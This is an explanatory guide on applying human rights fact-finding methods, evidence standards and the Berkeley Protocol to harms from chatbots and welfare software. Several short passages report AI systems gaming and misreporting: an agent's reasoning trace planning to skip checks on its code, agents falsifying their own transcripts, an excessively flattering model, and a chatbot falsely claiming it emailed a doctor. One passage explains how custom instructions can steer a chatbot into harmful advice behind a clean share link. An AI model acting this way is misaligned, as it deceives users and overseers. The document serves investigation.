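# Documenting harms from deployed AI systems with human rights monitoring methods: evidence standards, field observers and attribution

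## How human rights organisations establish facts

Human rights monitoring means collecting evidence of abuse, checking it, and publishing what can be confirmed. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, two of the best-known monitoring organisations, cannot compel anyone to answer questions. They depend on people agreeing to talk, and on a method careful enough that governments, courts and journalists will take the results seriously. Victims and witnesses supply most of the evidence. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or contributes to harm, much of the evidence consists of computer records, and it is unclear how much of the method still works.

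Two invented cases show why experience in interviewing witnesses may not be enough to establish harm from an AI system. In the first, a woman brings a monitor a 212-page transcript of her brother's conversations with a chatbot and says the chatbot talked him out of taking his medication. He is in hospital and too ill to speak. In the second, a welfare office clerk hands over a spreadsheet of 340 housing benefit claims that software refused, most of them from one district. The monitor has spent ten years learning how to interview frightened people, but she cannot use that experience to determine whether the transcript is complete, or whether the software refuses a larger share of claims from that district or the district simply files more.

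Each step of an ordinary human rights inquiry exists to prevent a particular mistake. Most of those mistakes are possible with computer records too, so the same steps can still help an investigator.

### The steps of an inquiry

Beston (2020), in *Ukweli*, a training handbook that Amnesty's Dutch section published, divides an inquiry into planning, collecting information, verifying it, comparing it with the law, and writing the report. She writes that many allegations of abuse are false, exaggerated or inaccurate, so an investigator has to check every one before making it public. The investigator tries to establish who did what to whom, when, where, how and why. Human Rights Watch's *About Our Research*, which explains how its more than 80 researchers work, describes nearly the same process and gives more of the reasons for it.

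Before interviewing victims and witnesses, researchers read the law, United Nations data, academic studies and press reports, partly to understand what witnesses will tell them and partly to decide where to go. Human Rights Watch used HIV prevalence rates to choose regions for an inquiry into drug treatment in Russia, and school districts' discipline rates and demographic statistics to choose locations for one into corporal punishment in Texas high schools. Without this background, researchers would tend to go wherever complaints were loudest. They can also compare an allegation with known patterns, but Beston warns that this does not settle whether the incident happened.

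Local activists, lawyers, doctors and journalists then help find the people who were there. This creates a risk of collusion, because one well-connected activist can supply ten witnesses who have all heard his version of events. So Beston has investigators ask how each source came to them, whether the sources know one another, and whether anyone has coordinated them.

Interviews take place in private, usually one to one, partly for confidentiality. Human Rights Watch also says that people who speak alone make independent statements, with less exaggeration and guesswork. Beston adds that an interviewer must never tell one witness what another has said, because the second witness may feel pressure to agree. She also requires each person's own informed consent, which matters for the invented transcript because the sister is willing to share it, but the conversations are her brother's.

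Most of the questions concern details such as ages, names, places and times. Someone who is inventing a story, or repeating a neighbour's, tends to run out of details. Asking for details also separates what a witness saw from what the witness concluded. In one of Beston's examples, an interviewee says the army carried out an attack, and the interviewer asks why he believes that. He may answer that the attackers drove a kind of vehicle only the army has, which is evidence, or he may have just assumed it was the army.

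Human Rights Watch researchers ask people to repeat or clarify earlier statements during an interview to expose false ones. Beston, however, tells interviewers to limit this because it can seem like an attack on the person's memory or honesty, and because traumatised people often confuse times and places or give several versions of the same event. Her caution seems right for many of the people these groups interview. If trauma alone often changes an answer, a changed answer is weak evidence of a lie, and comparing it with another person's account is a safer check.

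Comparing witnesses' accounts is the most important of these checks. Human Rights Watch argues that it is difficult and unlikely for several people to give the same details about an incident if the details are false. This is true only if the witnesses are independent of each other. Suppose three strangers all misremember the colour of a car, and each picks one of ten colours at random. All three will name the same colour one time in a hundred. If they agreed on a colour beforehand, they will name the same one every time, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. When testimony is the only evidence, Beston therefore requires enough interviewees, enough detail from each, no chance that they settled on a story beforehand, and consistency on specific points.

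Where they can, researchers also inspect physical evidence in person. They photograph scars, burnt houses and spent ammunition casings, and they measure craters. An investigator can misinterpret a crater, but its width does not depend on anyone's memory or politics. Court files, medical records and official statistics serve a similar purpose, but researchers also have to consider who wrote them and why.

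Before publishing, Human Rights Watch tries to reach the officials, commanders or armed groups it accuses, except where contact would endanger its researchers. Many refuse or never reply. Seeking a response gives the accused a right of reply and guards against investigators' errors, since the accused may know a fact that overturns the finding. According to Amnesty International's *FAQs*, Amnesty does a final check of every text for accuracy and impartiality before release, distinguishes allegations from undisputed facts in its findings, and issues corrections for errors.

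### Evidence other than testimony

Neither organisation relies on interviews alone, and some of their existing work is similar to the benefit spreadsheet. Human Rights Watch has used American sentencing data to show racial disparities in which juveniles receive life without parole, and patient payment records from hospitals in Burundi to show unfair treatment of patients. Sentencing data can show that courts sentence two groups differently without interviews with judges, but it does not explain why. Similarly, a list of refused claims can show a difference in treatment but not the reason for it.

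Both organisations also run specialist digital teams. Amnesty's Evidence Lab combines "individual testimonies with digital evidence streams", according to Amnesty International's *We tackle complex human rights research challenges*. These streams include satellite images, data analysis and open-source research, which uses material that anyone can lawfully see. Students at six partner universities make up the Lab's Digital Verification Corps and check whether videos and photographs from social media are authentic. Amnesty International's *An open source methodology for mapping tear gas misuse* (2020) describes how they worked through 500 videos, which the Lab used to map tear gas misuse in 22 countries and territories. The Lab's weapons analysts also work from images. Amnesty International's *Inside Amnesty's Crisis Evidence Lab* reports that the team identified US-supplied white phosphorus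 shells in photographs of Israeli munitions in October 2023.

The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026) describes a team of eight at Human Rights Watch. After the border fighting between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in 2022, Human Rights Watch analysed bullet holes and reconstructed trajectories in 3D to corroborate what eyewitnesses had told its researchers on the ground. The Independent reports that the team now uses AI itself, and that it used AI to analyse nearly 40,000 posts for an inquiry into killings of civilians in Burkina Faso.

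Human rights organisations can document an attack even when they cannot speak to witnesses. In March 2026, they investigated an attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on the country. Iran's authorities had shut down the internet, and researchers could not safely speak to anyone who had been there. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) draws on 18 videos and photographs, about 40 public satellite images going back 25 years, further commercial images, and interviews with two people who had spoken to witnesses and relatives. Amnesty International used similar methods, and its *USA/Iran* lists 28 videos, 30 photographs, a forensic pathologist's analysis and interviews with three people outside the country.

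The results were good on what happened, where and when. The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Human Rights Watch used satellite images to date the wall between them to 2016. An image taken at 10:23 that morning shows the school intact, and the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47, so the strike happened between those times. Munitions had directly hit at least eight structures, leaving small round holes in the roofs of several, which suggested accurate guided weapons rather than a stray missile.

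The number of dead was harder to establish. Iranian state media reported 168. Human Rights Watch gathered 82 names from official lists, caskets and body bags, and said it could not verify the total. Amnesty International also declined to confirm the total in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The official figures it cites give some reason for caution, because they put the number of children killed at "at least 110" but count 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120.

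The hardest fact to establish was who carried out the strike. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch that it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and the US military did not respond. Amnesty International identified a missile in one video as very likely an American Tomahawk, but that missile hit the compound, not the school. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the New York Times reported on March 11 that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible. Outside evidence had narrowed the question considerably, but the finding that came closest to an answer was from an investigation inside the institution under suspicion. Investigators trying to trace a harm to an AI company's product will probably need inside information at least as often.

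Some human rights researchers resist these methods. Sam Dubberley, then head of Amnesty's Evidence Lab, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that one of the biggest challenges of his job was persuading researchers used to testimonial interviews to work with new forms of data. Their reluctance is understandable. Beston herself holds that material from social media cannot replace interviews and field visits, because a video that plainly shows an abuse may still leave it unclear when the abuse happened, who the victims were and what led up to it.

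### Terms for AI cases

A monitor would document what is usually called an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms: injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. If the software wrongly denied people a benefit they had a right to, the refusals are an AI incident. Because the definition includes indirect harm, it can cover the brother's case, even though any harm from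 the chatbot came through his own decision to stop his medication. The OECD uses the term AI hazard for cases where harm could plausibly follow but has not.

The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it on or for people. In the benefits case, a software firm that built the scoring model would be the developer and the welfare office would be the deployer. One company can be both, such as a firm that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public. The distinction affects the legal side of an inquiry because human rights groups often reserve the word "violation" for states and call the same conduct by a company or an armed group an "abuse". When a private body is responsible, Beston has investigators also ask whether the government knew, or should have known, and failed to act.

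An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions one that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable.

A log is a computer system's record of its inputs, outputs and actions. For a refused claim, it might show the applicant's data, the score, the refusal and the time. A transcript is the part of a log that shows an exchange with an AI system, like the brother's 212 pages, or the steps an agent took in its work. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Ezell and colleagues note that during a test of one of OpenAI's agents, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Outsiders seldom see such material.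 Reporting to the public databases of AI incidents is voluntary, so entries usually leave out sensitive material, including reasoning traces.

### What the usual method assumes

The kind of inquiry Human Rights Watch describes depends on having a witness to the act, a place to visit and an identifiable person responsible. At Minab, there were witnesses and a ruined school, but they were hard to reach. Both organisations have methods for investigating countries that keep them out. In an AI case, there may be no witnesses or site to reach.

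A claimant whose housing benefit was refused by software can describe the letter, the eviction and the nights in a car, and an interviewer can check all of this by the usual methods. She cannot describe how the software made the decision, because nobody witnessed it. A chatbot user can describe more, because he read each message as it arrived. But if he was alone, the interviewer has no second witness to compare his account with, and the only witness is also the person harmed.

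Investigators of AI harms have no fixed site to visit, because a company can alter its software overnight, whereas rubble stays more or less where it fell until it is cleared. Ezell and colleagues use the example of an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI on April 25, 2025, that made the model excessively flattering. An investigator who tested a different version would have missed the behaviour in question, possibly without knowing it. Amnesty has published a toolkit for investigating algorithms, but investigators still need to test the version that was in use when the harm occurred.

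Investigators also need to identify who acted. In a shooting, a soldier fired, usually on an officer's order. The 340 refusals may involve an engineer who chose the training data, a manager who set the cut-off score and a clerk who posted the letters, none of whom decided to refuse anybody in particular. Even the developer may not know which of its choices caused the harm. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause in the GPT-4o case was not obvious to OpenAI, whose best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may together have made the model flatter users.

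## How sure an organisation must be before it publishes

Investigators are rarely certain when they publish, so they work to a standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before stating something as a finding. Lawyers distinguish four main standards, listed here from lowest to highest.

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Consistent information that would lead a reasonable, ordinarily prudent person to believe the event happened | UN fact-finding missions; International Criminal Court judges deciding on an arrest warrant |
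| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | Civil courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | US courts in some civil cases, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal courts deciding on guilt |

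The balance of probabilities means a likelihood above 50%, but the other three standards have no agreed number. Lawyers usually rank reasonable grounds below the balance of probabilities, because a prudent person can have good reason to believe something before hearing the other side.

Human rights work at the United Nations usually uses the lowest standard, reasonable grounds. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) reviewed UN missions that had used digital evidence and found that all of them applied this standard. Such missions have little time and no power to compel evidence, so they cannot examine a case as thoroughly as a court. Participants at a meeting summarised in the Geneva Academy's *Commissions of Inquiry* (2011) concluded that the criminal standard "has no place in commissions of inquiry".

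Many missions turn the standard into a rule about sources. According to Ali and colleagues, primary sources include interviews with witnesses, an authority's public admissions and what investigators saw for themselves, while secondary sources include second-hand testimony and other groups' reports. A finding needs at least one primary source and something else that corroborates it, so no number of secondary sources is enough on its own. Under this rule, the brother's own account of the conversations in the chatbot case would be primary, and his sister's account of what he told her would be secondary.

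People often confuse the standard of proof with admissibility and reliability. Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item of evidence at all. Human rights organisations can consider any evidence, although some follow guides such as the Berkeley Protocol, which covers online evidence, so that courts can use their material later. Reliability is how far an investigator can trust a single item. The standard of proof applies to a claim, after the investigator has weighed all the evidence together. The 212-page transcript could be perfectly reliable and still not prove that the chatbot caused the brother to stop his medication, because he might have stopped anyway.

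### Whether Amnesty and Human Rights Watch have a fixed standard

Neither organisation seems to commit publicly to one standard for all its work. Human Rights Watch describes in detail how it gathers and compares evidence, but does not name a level of certainty that a finding must reach.

Amnesty has named a standard for at least one report. In December 2024 it accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, which required it to show intent. Amnesty International (2025) explained that it had applied the International Court of Justice's test, under which intent must be the "only reasonable inference" from a pattern of conduct. This is demanding because one reasonable alternative explanation is enough to fail the test. But when it announced the report, Amnesty International (2024) wrote that it had found "sufficient basis to conclude" that Israel had committed genocide, and readers could not tell from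 that phrase how sure it was.

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argued on the legal website Just Security that Amnesty had not met the high standard, had tried to loosen it, and had reached some questionable conclusions even by the looser standard. Amnesty's supporters would dispute all of this. Organisations have a good reason to publish the standard they use, because critics can only argue about whether it was met if they know what it was.

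The International Bar Association and Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Guidelines on International Human Rights Fact-Finding Visits and Reports*, a 2009 code for non-governmental organisations, describes identifying the standard used as good practice. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Human Rights Fact Finding Guidelines launched* says that no agreed international standards for such reports existed at the time, although courts and tribunals often cited these reports as evidence of the facts. In Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023), the organisation's board recommended revising Amnesty's standards on how much evidence is needed to find a violation, particularly a pattern of violations.

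### Checks before publication

A researcher who has spent weeks with victims may find it hard to doubt them, so other people check the work. At Human Rights Watch, researchers answer to a divisional or programme director. The legal and policy office and the programme office check their work for accuracy and balance. Amnesty International has a first review, a legal review and a final review.

Disclosing the method lets outsiders check the findings too. The International Bar Association and Raoul Wallenberg Institute recommend that reports describe how investigators conducted interviews, identify secondary sources, and disclose any unverified third-party evidence and anything that hindered the investigators. If team members disagree about the conclusions, the organisation should consider publishing the dissent. For an AI case, a comparable disclosure would include the system version, the conversation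 dates and who selected the transcripts.

Amnesty International's guidelines say that giving the accused a "fair and reasonable" right of reply is essential for all planned publications, with exceptions only for strong, documented reasons. If the accused does not answer, the organisation should note that in the published report. A right of reply does not allow the accused to edit the report, so a company that can redact an outside report, as OpenAI could in one case, has much more control than a right of reply would give it.

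After publication, the remaining safeguard is to correct errors. Amnesty International does this, but its *Feedback Mechanism* (2021) states that the organisation cannot respond to every criticism of its substantive work, partly because each side in a conflict tends to find criticism of itself unjustified. This limit is reasonable given Amnesty's resources, but it means that a valid objection can be missed among many invalid ones.

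### The Kuwait incubators, 1990

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, spoke to a human rights caucus of the US Congress. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them to die on the floor. Amnesty could not work inside occupied Kuwait, so it relied on people who had left. In a report that December, it repeated the story and put the number of dead babies at more than 300.

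President George H. W. Bush and members of Congress cited the story in the weeks before Congress authorised war in January 1991. After the war, Amnesty's researchers were able to visit Kuwait's hospitals. In April 1991 Amnesty announced that it had found no reliable evidence that Iraqi soldiers had killed babies by removing them from incubators. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. A public relations firm had helped prepare her appearance for a group that the Kuwaiti government funded.

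A rule requiring a first-hand source would not have stopped this story, because Nayirah claimed to be one. It would have helped more to ask Beston's questions about how each source came forward and whether anyone had coordinated them. Amnesty could also have asked whether the hospitals had anything like 300 incubators. Staff who had left Kuwait might have answered that without anyone entering the country.

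Amnesty corrected the error about four months after making it, which was fairly quick given that it first had to wait for a war to end. But the story had already contributed to the debate over whether to fight, so the correction could do little about the most serious consequence of the mistake.

### Ukrainian forces, 2022

On August 4, 2022, about five months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Amnesty published a press release accusing Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing themselves in populated areas. President Volodymyr Zelensky criticised Amnesty, the director of its Ukrainian office resigned, and some of its staff elsewhere received death threats. Russia's censor had been blocking Amnesty's website since March, but Meduza (2022), an independent Russian news outlet, found that pro-Kremlin media eagerly reported the release and focused almost entirely on the allegations against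 Ukraine.

Amnesty commissioned outside reviews, including *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release* (Gillard, Heller and colleagues, 2023), which gave the unanimous view of five specialists in the law of war. The panel read the successive drafts and interviewed nearly all the staff involved, but could not check the facts on the ground itself. It did not doubt the staff's good faith, and it rejected the popular complaint that nobody should criticise a country for how it defends itself.

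The panel found the main factual claim reasonably well supported. Amnesty's researchers had documented at least 42 cases in 19 towns and villages of soldiers operating near civilians, including 22 cases involving schools and six involving hospitals. The legal claim was weaker. The law requires a defending army to take precautions for civilians "to the maximum extent feasible", so soldiers being in a school does not establish a violation if they had no workable alternative. Amnesty's researchers believed equally good positions were available elsewhere, but their own opinion was the only evidence for this. The army might have needed a particular firing angle for its artillery, a line of sight for radar, or a building with water and electricity.

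Gillard and colleagues concluded that Amnesty had enough evidence to write that Ukrainian forces "could or might" have broken the law, but not enough to write that they did. An organisation whose evidence falls short of its standard for an accusation can therefore publish a weaker claim that the evidence supports, instead of staying silent.

The word "pattern" caused a separate problem. Amnesty wrote that Ukrainian forces "routinely" set up bases in schools, and the military had used 22 of the 29 schools that Amnesty's researchers visited. But the researchers were in the area to investigate Russian attacks, so they had presumably gone to schools in or near places that Russia had hit. They could infer little from those 29 schools about the thousands of others in the region.

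All of the usual checks were in place, and staff carried out most of them in some form. A member of the communications staff wrote most of the drafts with very little input from the legal adviser, and nobody prepared a separate legal analysis. The 1,700-word limit meant that anyone adding a qualification had to cut something else. Several staff raised much the same objections that the panel later made, but according to Amnesty International, no document collected them, and some reviewers, including the secretary general, commented without knowing what earlier reviewers had said. Amnesty's Evidence Lab asked colleagues to remove a sentence implying that satellite images confirmed the soldiers' presence near civilians, but it stayed in, even though the images only confirmed destruction nearby.

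Amnesty also handled the right of reply poorly. Staff agreed on July 15 to write to the Ukrainian defence ministry but did not send the letter until July 27, and asked for an answer by August 3. That day, Amnesty's Ukrainian office heard informally that the ministry was too busy to answer before publication. Amnesty still published on schedule. Its staff had expected no answer because the ministry had not replied to Human Rights Watch about similar concerns, but Human Rights Watch had waited more than two months before publishing. Staff told the panel that there was no particular urgency, and the other review team thought Amnesty's media calendar had largely determined the deadline.

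Amnesty first acknowledged the criticism but reaffirmed its findings, according to *Amnesty International and the August 2022 Ukraine Report*. It then announced an external review, saying "We want to understand what exactly went wrong", according to the Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues*. The panel finished in February 2023, but the New York Times obtained its conclusions in April, before Amnesty's board had published them, according to IMI's *Independent reviewers find faults in Amnesty International's report* (2023). A spokesperson then called the review part of "an ongoing internal learning process", according to The Guardian's *Leaked Amnesty review finds own Ukraine report ‘legally questionable’*.

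The board was franker in its eventual report, which accepted that the quality checks and the time for a reply had been inadequate and linked to the panel's full text. Among other changes, the board recommended a log of serious concerns, visible to everyone approving a publication, with a note of how staff had dealt with each one. A small group could easily copy this. A group documenting a chatbot's harms might have one technical volunteer who notices that a transcript skips from one date to another, and that objection needs to reach whoever signs off the report.

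### Four claims about an AI system

A complaint about an AI system usually contains several claims. For example, a woman might believe that a chatbot told her brother to stop taking his medication, that he stopped because of this advice, and that the company is to blame. She may also suspect that the chatbot gives other people the same advice. These claims need different evidence, and there are good reasons to hold them to different standards of proof.

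An organisation should have clear and convincing evidence that the system produced a particular output before it publishes that claim. Anyone can easily fake a transcript by editing the text of a web page before taking a screenshot. Good evidence often exists, because the user's account or the company's servers may hold a copy. The other claims about the brother also depend on this one. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that the chatbot gave the advice, 80% sure that the advice, if given, made him stop, and 80% sure that the company is responsible if both are true. The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even though each step looks fairly safe. Raising the first figure to 95% brings the overall probability to about 61%.

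To say that a system does something regularly, an investigator has to estimate how often it happens. The balance of probabilities seems a high enough standard for this, provided the organisation publishes the estimate and explains where its cases came from. If the estimate is wrong, the company is well placed to correct it, because it knows how many conversations took place and outsiders don't. But the mistake about the schools is easy to repeat. People bring transcripts to a monitor because something went wrong, so even if all 30 transcripts were alarming, they would not show that the chatbot usually behaves that way.

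The balance of probabilities also suits the claim that an output caused harm to a particular person. Civil courts use this standard to decide compensation for injuries, which often have several possible causes. The brother's illness, a side effect or an argument with his doctor might each have led him to stop his medication, and a monitor who had to rule out all of them beyond reasonable doubt could almost never make a finding. If the evidence does not meet the lower standard, the monitor can still write that the chatbot's advice may have contributed.

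Responsibility is the hardest claim to establish. As Gillard and colleagues explain, investigators can establish some violations from their effects alone, such as torture or the use of a banned weapon, but others depend on what the accused knew, intended or could have done differently, which investigators usually cannot learn from victims. Whether a company is responsible for a chatbot's advice is mostly a question of the second kind. It may depend on whether staff knew about earlier cases, what they tested and whether a safer design was feasible. It also matters whether the company caused the harm or contributed to it.

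Reasonable grounds should be enough for an organisation to call for an investigation by a regulator or court that can demand the company's records. The organisation should have clear and convincing evidence before it states as a finding that a named company or person is responsible. That is stricter than the practice of UN missions, which make findings against states on reasonable grounds. But UN missions have often been more careful with individuals. In 2005 the UN's commission on Darfur listed 51 suspects in a sealed file instead of publishing their names.

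A strict standard rewards secrecy, because a company could prevent any finding against it by refusing to release its records. The panel's approach to Ukraine reduces this problem. Gillard and colleagues wanted Amnesty to make a serious attempt to get the army's explanation, even if it expected to fail, but they accepted that patterns of conduct or other circumstantial evidence can sometimes support a firm conclusion without one. An organisation could therefore ask the company specific questions during its research, allow weeks for an answer, and publish the questions along with any refusal. If several users had reported the same dangerous advice to the company months earlier, copies of their complaints and its replies would show what the company knew, even without its internal records.

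### How much a second item of evidence adds

Corroboration can move a claim from a lower standard to a higher one. Suppose a monitor has no idea whether the chatbot told the brother to stop his medication, so she starts with even odds, or 1 to 1. She then receives the transcript and judges that she would be four times as likely to receive such a transcript if the chatbot had given the advice as if it had not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

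Next, the company gives the brother's lawyer its own record of the conversation, which contains the same advice. A real server record would probably deserve more weight than the transcript, but suppose it is also four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second item is instead only the sister's printout of the file she had already sent, the probability stays at 80%, because the printout would exist whether or not the file was genuine.

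Many cases fall between these two. If the second item partly depends on the first, it might multiply the odds by 1.5, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. The result also depends on how likely the monitor thought the claim was at first. If she had started at 10%, one item would have brought her to 31% and two independent items to 64%. Investigators seldom know the real numbers, so they shouldn't publish a figure like 94% as though they had measured it. The calculation is useful because it makes the monitor consider how surprising the second item would be if the claim were false, given that she has already seen the first.

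It is less clear when two transcripts from the same model count as independent, and the answer depends on the claim. Suppose a stranger in another city provides a transcript in which the same chatbot tells her to stop taking her medication. This makes the sister's story somewhat more plausible because it shows that the system can produce such advice, but it doesn't show that the 212 pages are complete or unaltered.

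The stranger's transcript is much better evidence that the chatbot does this regularly. Both conversations come from the same model, but that is no problem when the monitor wants to measure that model's behaviour. The evidence is weaker if something else connects them. The two users might have copied the same prompt from a forum, or one campaign group might have picked both transcripts out of thousands. Two conversations from one person's account may also be connected, because some chatbots carry information over from earlier conversations.

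Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a monitor who runs a prompt 50 times can learn how often that prompt leads to bad advice, but not how often 50 different patients would receive it. With the randomness switched off, the repeated runs may be little more than copies of the first. If two strangers each get a reply from the chatbot stating that its developer removed a medical safety filter last spring, the monitor does not have two sources for that claim, because both replies came from the same model.

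## Obtaining logs and checking that they are authentic

A company's own record of a chat usually deserves more weight than a printout from the user's family, mainly because fewer people have had a chance to change it. The table ranks six common forms of evidence that outsiders get, from weakest to strongest proof that an AI system produced a particular output.

| Form | Who could have altered it | What it may omit |
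|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone who edited the page first or handled the image later | Everything outside the frame |
| User's data export | The user, and anyone who has held the files since | Deleted chats; the company's hidden instructions to the model |
| Public share link | The company; the user can choose what to share but cannot retype the replies | The user's settings, stored memories and other conversations |
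| Investigator's recording of the user's account | The company and the investigator | Chats the user deleted beforehand; the company's hidden instructions |
| Deployer's log | The deployer | Anything the deployer did not record, often including how the model reached its output |
| Developer's server log | The developer | Anything the developer never stored, deleted or lost |

A screenshot is best treated as a lead. Sometimes it is the best evidence available, because an agent working in a text window on someone's computer may not produce a shareable web page.

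According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user can request a copy of his account data and receive it in a compressed folder within seven days. The folder contains his conversations in JSON, a plain-text format that anyone can open and edit. An investigator can remove most of the risk of tampering by sitting with the user while he downloads the folder and copying it immediately. The export will not include chats he has already deleted, and people with ChatGPT Business or Enterprise accounts have to ask their employer for their data instead.

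An export can also include replies the user never saw. Google's *Export Gemini data* explains that its Gemini chatbot writes three draft replies to each prompt but shows the user one by default, and that the export includes all three. An investigator who finds a dangerous reply in the file therefore needs to ask the user which replies he saw.

If the user agrees, the observer can record her screen while he signs in on her computer and opens the original conversation. The page then comes directly from the company, so he cannot edit it first. Typing his prompt into her own account would test the system but would not document what happened to him.

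The welfare office's log may be the only record of what data the software received for the 340 refused benefit claims. The clerk's spreadsheet is presumably an extract from that log, and he could have left out rows. The office, which is under suspicion, could have altered the log itself.

A developer's server log can include the model's version, the memories the system retrieved and the system prompt, which is the hidden instructions a company places before the user's first message. A log is more credible if it damages the company that kept it, because the company had little reason to invent it. An investigator should look for other evidence to support a log that clears the company. AI agents have also sometimes falsified their own transcripts.

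Developers also lose records by accident. OpenAI reported on its status page that a mistake in a software migration in November 2025 had stopped it recording some audit events for business customers. The audit events were administrative actions, such as creating an access key or removing a user, not conversations. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, so OpenAI found the problem only when a customer reported it in February 2026. It could reconstruct many of the events but had permanently lost the details of who carried them out.

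### Whether a share link can be faked

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of transcripts that people posted on X, argues that public share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is roughly right about the words on the page. If the address is really on chatgpt.com and not a lookalike site, OpenAI's servers supplied the text, and the user could not have typed the chatbot's replies herself.

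A user who shares a ChatGPT conversation as evidence of harm could have arranged for the chatbot to write the harmful replies. ChatGPT lets users save custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. Someone with a grudge against the company could save an instruction such as "if I ask about my tablets, tell me to stop taking them", ask an innocent question about tablets, and share the result. The model might refuse, but the user could keep trying and share only the attempt that worked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a shared link do not see these instructions. Free users can save up to 1,500 characters of instructions and most paying users up to 5,000, which is more than enough for a script.

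Memory creates a similar problem even when nobody is dishonest. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that shared links leave out the list of sources it used. If a user told the chatbot last week that he was writing a play about a bad doctor, he might get a strange answer today, and the link wouldn't show why. The omission can also protect the company. Suppose the chatbot advised a user to stop his medication. That advice looks much worse if an earlier chat contained his diagnosis and his last hospital admission, but the link wouldn't reveal this. The user can see the list of sources, but OpenAI warns that it may not include every factor that shaped a reply.

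The user also controls how much of the conversation is visible. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that users can limit a link to a single reply. A link from a personal account is a snapshot, so it omits later messages, including any in which the chatbot corrected itself. The user can update the snapshot, which changes the text at the same address, or delete the conversation, which removes the link. An investigator should therefore save the page on the day she finds it.

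An investigator who has only a link can reasonably write that ChatGPT produced the text. To write that it gave the advice in response to an ordinary question, she needs to see the custom instructions and whatever the user can show her of the chatbot's memory. A data export includes the custom instructions and lists the identifying code of each shared conversation, so she can also check that the link came from the user's account.

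### Authentic, complete and true

People who ask whether a transcript is "real" may be asking whether it is authentic, complete or true. A transcript is authentic if it is what its source says it is and nobody has altered it, complete if it includes everything that bears on the claim, and true if the statements in it are correct.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that it has emailed his doctor, though it has no access to email. A full server log of the conversation is authentic and complete, even though the chatbot's statement is false. If the patient shares only that reply, leaving out his earlier request that the chatbot play a nurse in a story, the transcript is authentic but incomplete. If he deletes the chat by mistake, retypes it from memory and presents the result as a screenshot, the screenshot is fake even if he remembered every word correctly. An investigator who proves that it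 is fake has not shown that the conversation never took place.

In lawsuits, companies may dispute whether logs are complete rather than whether they are authentic. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the complaint used selective portions of his chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. A monitor who publishes excerpts should expect the same response and read the whole conversation first, even if she quotes only five lines.

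### Preserving a chat under the Berkeley Protocol

Human rights investigators already have a standard guide to handling online evidence, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published jointly by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley. It divides an investigation into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators may repeat this cycle many times, because analysis usually uncovers something else to look for.

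Suppose a woman posts on a public forum that a chatbot told her to stop taking her epilepsy medication, and includes a share link. During the online inquiry, the monitor records the question under investigation, the search engine and search terms used, and how the monitor reached the post. The Berkeley Protocol suggests deciding at this stage what would count as exonerating information. The monitor might therefore search for posts in which the same chatbot told people to see a doctor before changing their medication.

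In the preliminary assessment, the monitor decides whether to collect the page. She considers whether it is relevant and seems reliable, how likely it is to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties she would take on by holding it. This page could disappear as soon as the woman deletes her chat, so there is reason to act quickly. It also contains health information, so the monitor would have to store it securely.

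To meet the minimum standard for evidence in court, the monitor should save the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. She should also save the forum post and the replies to it, and record her own name, her computer's internet address and any false identity she used. Chatbot pages often load their text after the page opens, so she should check that her saved copy contains the conversation.

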